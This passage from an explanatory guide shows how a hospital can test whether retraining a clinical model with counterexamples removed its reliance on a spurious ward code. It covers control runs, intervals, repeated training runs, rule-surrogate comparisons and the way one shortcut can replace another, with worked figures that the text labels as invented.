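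Suppose LIME highlights five words in a post, three of them relevant, and a person has marked ten relevant words. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4. Even if all five were relevant, F1 would be only 0.67, so scores from before and after retraining are comparable only if LIME highlights the same number of words each time. Teso and Kersting similarly compared LIME's top words on test posts with the words their statistical procedure had selected.

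If a clinician has marked only irrelevant features, the hospital can't calculate an F1 score, because that also requires knowing which features are relevant. It can instead count how many explanations highlight the rejected feature, for example 120 of 200 before retraining and 15 of 200 afterwards.

### A worked example with a control

Suppose the hospital changes the ward code in 500 records, from B4 to another ward or from another ward to B4. It tests the original model, the corrected model, and a control that the vendor trained on the original data plus as many randomly chosen ordinary records as there were counterexamples. The counts are invented.

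| Model | Predictions changed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 38% | 34% to 42% |
| Retrained with counterexamples | 35 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| Retrained with random additions | 170 | 34% | 30% to 38% |

The share fell by 31 percentage points (interval 26 to 36) between the original and the corrected model. The choice of records can't explain a fall that large, but more data or a fresh training run might. The control had both, and the corrected model's share was still 27 points lower than the control's (22 to 32), so the content of the counterexamples probably accounts for most of the fall. The control's share was 4 points below the original's (−2 to 10), so the random additions may have had no effect.

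These intervals treat the three results as independent, although all the models were run on the same 500 records. Comparing the models record by record usually gives a narrower interval. If 40 predictions changed only in the original model and 20 only in the control, the interval for the 4-point difference is 1 to 7, which excludes zero. The hospital should keep the result for each record, not just the totals.

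A clinician should read the 35 remaining cases. Some may involve intensive care, where a different ward can justify a different answer. Alavi recommends checking a sample of altered inputs for this problem before relying on them. In an experiment with bird photographs, one proposed alteration replaced the bird but kept the old label, and an automatic check found all 50 sampled examples wrong.

Alavi also gives an upper limit on the error rate for altered cases, which works for any model:

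$$
\text{error}\le \hat e+\varepsilon_1+\frac{\hat\Gamma+\varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta}.
$$

Here ê is the error rate on ordinary records, Γ̂ is the share of predictions that the alteration changes, and δ̄ is an upper limit on the share of alterations that changed the right answer. The ε terms allow for sample size. Suppose the corrected model has an 8% error rate on 1,000 ordinary records, the alteration changes 7% of its predictions, and a clinician checks 50 alterations and finds none that changed the right answer. With 95% confidence, the limit is 0.08 + 0.045 + (0.07 + 0.064)/(1 − 0.079) ≈ 0.27.

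That is a weak guarantee. The limits in the bird experiment were also loose, at 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured values were 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit applies only to the alterations tested, and only if the hospital did not use the same records to choose the correction.

Control runs are informative in real experiments too, as with the random teacher for counterfactuals. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used models that score an image for understandable concepts and predict from those scores, so the models were not opaque. Six people removed concepts they considered spurious, which were mostly backgrounds for the bird photographs. With one type of model, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 71.9% at first, 74.4% after removal alone, and 72.5% after removal and ordinary retraining. Retraining on data that Enouen and Galhotra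 had reweighted and altered to match the feedback raised it to 79.4%. Comparing only 71.9% with 79.4% would have credited the altered data with any benefit from removing the concepts.

### Stability on unaffected records

A correction can improve a model's overall accuracy and still harm people it was not meant to affect. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that Bansal and colleagues documented. Users of a readmission model had learned to trust it for elderly patients, but an update that raised overall accuracy introduced errors for those patients.

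For the asthma correction, the unaffected records are those of patients without asthma. For the ward correction, the hospital can use the 310 records on which reversing the ward did not change the original model's prediction, since every record has a ward. Some predictions will change after any retraining, and the control shows how many. If 12 of the 310 predictions differ from the original model's after the correction and 10 differ in the control, the correction has probably caused little disturbance. If the figures are 45 and 10, the hospital should read the 45 cases and compare them with the known outcomes.

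### Repeated training runs

The intervals in the worked example reflect uncertainty from the choice of 500 records, but not from randomness in training. Two runs on the same file can produce different models because training may start from random weights and take the examples in random order. A vendor may also change its settings or add data without telling the hospital. If the control run was in March and the correction run was in June, such a change could explain the difference between their results.

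Suppose the vendor trains five models of each kind, all in the same week, and the hospital repeats the ward test on each:

| Training file | Predictions changed in five runs | Mean | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterexamples | 35, 52, 28, 61, 44 | 44 | 28 to 60 |
| With random additions | 170, 181, 158, 176, 165 | 170 | 159 to 181 |

The correction clearly works, but the first run made it look more effective than it is. The result of a sixth run could plausibly fall anywhere between 4 and 84, which matters if the vendor retrains every month.

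Results from real experiments can vary even more. For Enouen and Galhotra's other type of model, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs averaged 51.9% after correction, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points over six sessions. Part of that variation came from differences between the six people who gave feedback.

A hospital that can retrain the model only once can still test the new model, and that may be enough to decide whether to use it. But the hospital can't tell from one run whether the result came from the correction or from luck, and it can't expect the next run to turn out the same.

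### Describing the differences with rules

The four tests look for changes the hospital already has in mind. To find others, Nair and colleagues compare two versions of a model through rule surrogates, using only their predictions:

1. Fit a small set of if-then rules to the old model's predictions.
2. Fit another set to the new model's predictions, with a penalty for dropping an old rule. Nair and colleagues call this grounding.
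3. Match each old rule with the most similar new one.
4. Show the user the rules that differ or have no match.

Without the penalty, correlated features could lead the two surrogates to learn different rules that make nearly the same predictions, so the user might see changes that exist only in the surrogates.

One measure of similarity uses the records that satisfy each rule:

$$
S(r_1,r_2)=\frac{\text{records that satisfy both rules}}{\text{records that satisfy at least one}}.
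$$

If 300 applicants satisfy "age > 30 and income > 50,000" and 500 satisfy "age > 26 and income > 50,000", the similarity is 300/500 = 0.6. The other measure compares the wording of the rules, giving 1 point for an identical condition and 0.5 for a condition with a changed value, so these two rules score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of 569 to 1.3 million records. They picked one rule, changed the labels of records that only this rule covered, and retrained the model. With a small penalty, the comparison almost always identified the altered rule when they had changed all or nearly all of those labels, and did so less often when they had changed fewer. With the largest penalty, old rules remained even though the data no longer supported them, which would hide a successful correction.

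They also compared two types of model for predicting income, whose accuracies were 0.80 and 0.84. The similarity of their rule sets was only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rules had a match, and four appeared only for the more accurate model. But the rules for the less accurate model reproduced only 81% of its predictions, compared with 94% for the other, so some of the apparent difference between the models may arise because the rules approximate the less accurate one poorly.

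A hospital can check a reported difference by taking the records that satisfy the changed rule and submitting them to both versions of the model, or by looking up the saved outputs. It could also label each record "changed" or "unchanged" and fit one set of rules to those labels. This would avoid comparing two approximations, but Nair and colleagues did not test this method.

### Better explanations, same behaviour

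Attributions, like a language model's stated reasons, can improve while the model keeps making the same mistakes. The ward can drop off LIME's list when another feature's score rises, even if the ward's score stays at 0.17. A model can also switch from relying on the ward to relying on the doctor's name. An image classifier can use the right object but rely on its size, as with the follicles, and Satriani and colleagues' overlap scores can't detect that fault.

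The tests are therefore most useful together:

| Altering the ward changes predictions | Accuracy on real cases where the ward misleads | Explanations highlight the ward | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | High | Seldom | The correction worked |
| Often | Low | Seldom | Only the explanations improved |
| Seldom | Low | Seldom | Another feature has taken the ward's place |
| Seldom | High | Often | The explainer is unreliable here |

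The third row shows why altered records are not enough. Changing only the ward leaves the doctor's name in place, so the model passes the dependence test. In a real case where the ward misleads, the doctor's name often misleads too, so the model gets the case wrong.

### One shortcut replacing another

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Li and colleagues tested whether correcting one shortcut makes a model do worse on another. The table gives the points of accuracy each model lost on UrbanCars relative to its score on the ordinary mixture. GroupDRO, one of the methods compared with CFKD earlier, received labels for only one of the two features.

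| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Altered images (CF+F Aug) | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for either the background or the object more than doubled the loss when the other was misleading. Li and colleagues say that the altered images also worsened reliance on the background, but the difference of 0.7 points is too small to mean much without a margin of error.

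Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of altered image and combines the results. A vendor's customer can't do this, but can supply all the altered images together. Li and colleagues tested that approach with a single final layer on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Adding a watermark to the test images then lowered accuracy by 6.7 points instead of 25.4, compared with 6.2 for the full method. The losses from changed textures and backgrounds shrank only slightly.

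A group's accuracy can fall even if the model relies on the remaining shortcut no more than before. Alavi explains this with a simple additive model. Suppose the medical evidence contributes 2.0 to the score for the right answer, the ward 1.5 and the patient's insurance type 2.5, and the last two count against the right answer when they mislead:

| Cases | Score before | Score after removing the ward's influence |
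|---|---|---|
| Only the ward misleads | 2.0 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 | 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Only insurance misleads | 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both mislead | 2.0 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2.0 | 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

A positive score gives the right answer. When only insurance misleads, the prediction was right because the ward happened to outweigh the misleading evidence. Removing the ward's influence makes the prediction wrong, even though the effect of insurance stays at 2.5 throughout. To test whether retraining made a model rely more on a second feature, a user has to change that feature alone and compare how much the log odds shift before and after retraining.

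In Alavi's model, correcting another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can make individual groups worse. The same happened with photographs of birds that had misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Correcting for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi used AI tools to draft the proofs and design the experiments, so independent checks would be valuable. It is less clear how shortcuts interact in more realistic settings. *MiMu* (2025) describes the effect as unknown and suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one.

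A retrained model can also replace the feature the user rejected with a closely related one. After people removed background concepts such as "forest" and "tree" from Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier, ordinary retraining introduced "bamboo". Testing only for the named concepts would have missed it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the broader criticism that such tests confirm a model avoids known shortcuts but not that it uses meaningful features.

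The retrained model's mistakes can help identify a feature it now relies on in place of the corrected one. Alavi compares cases that a model gets wrong or is unsure about with cases it gets right confidently, looks for differences in their surroundings, and tests each difference by altering it. In one run, this process revealed the watermark only after the background had been corrected. A hospital could likewise check whether the remaining errors share an insurance type or a doctor, then alter that feature in new records.

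### Accepting, repeating or undoing a retraining

The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results, and ask the vendor to keep the old model so the hospital can switch back to it. The limits below are examples, since the right ones depend on how serious a mistake would be.

| Decision | Results that justify it |
|---|---|
| Accept | The upper end of the interval for changed predictions is at most 10%, worst-group accuracy meets the hospital's minimum, no group has lost more than 2 points, and unaffected records changed about as much as in the control |
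| Repeat | Dependence fell clearly further than in the control but not far enough, or another shortcut has appeared |
| Undo | Worst-group accuracy fell, unaffected patients got worse predictions, or the model did no better than the control and lost accuracy |

The corrected model in the worked example narrowly meets the first condition, since the upper end of its interval is 9.6%. The hospital should not rely on the model's explanations alone to decide whether it changed as intended. If they still highlight the ward after the model has passed the other tests, the hospital should check the explainer before ordering more training.

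If the hospital retrains the model again, it should keep the earlier counterexamples in the file and add new ones for whatever went wrong, or the first shortcut may return. It also needs a final test set that it has not used to choose between versions, since the best of ten scores may be partly luck.

Retraining can improve accuracy for some groups and reduce it for others, so evaluators may have to judge which errors matter most. When Alavi corrected only for the watermark, accuracy on birds with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, while accuracy on birds with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. If the features mislead independently and as often as they did in training, these groups make up 0.5% and 4.5% of cases, respectively. Per 10,000 cases, the correction would then prevent about 10 errors in the smaller group and add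 about 26 in the larger one. A hospital might still accept a similar result if the ten prevented errors involved patients in danger, but it would do better to correct the second misleading feature before using the model.
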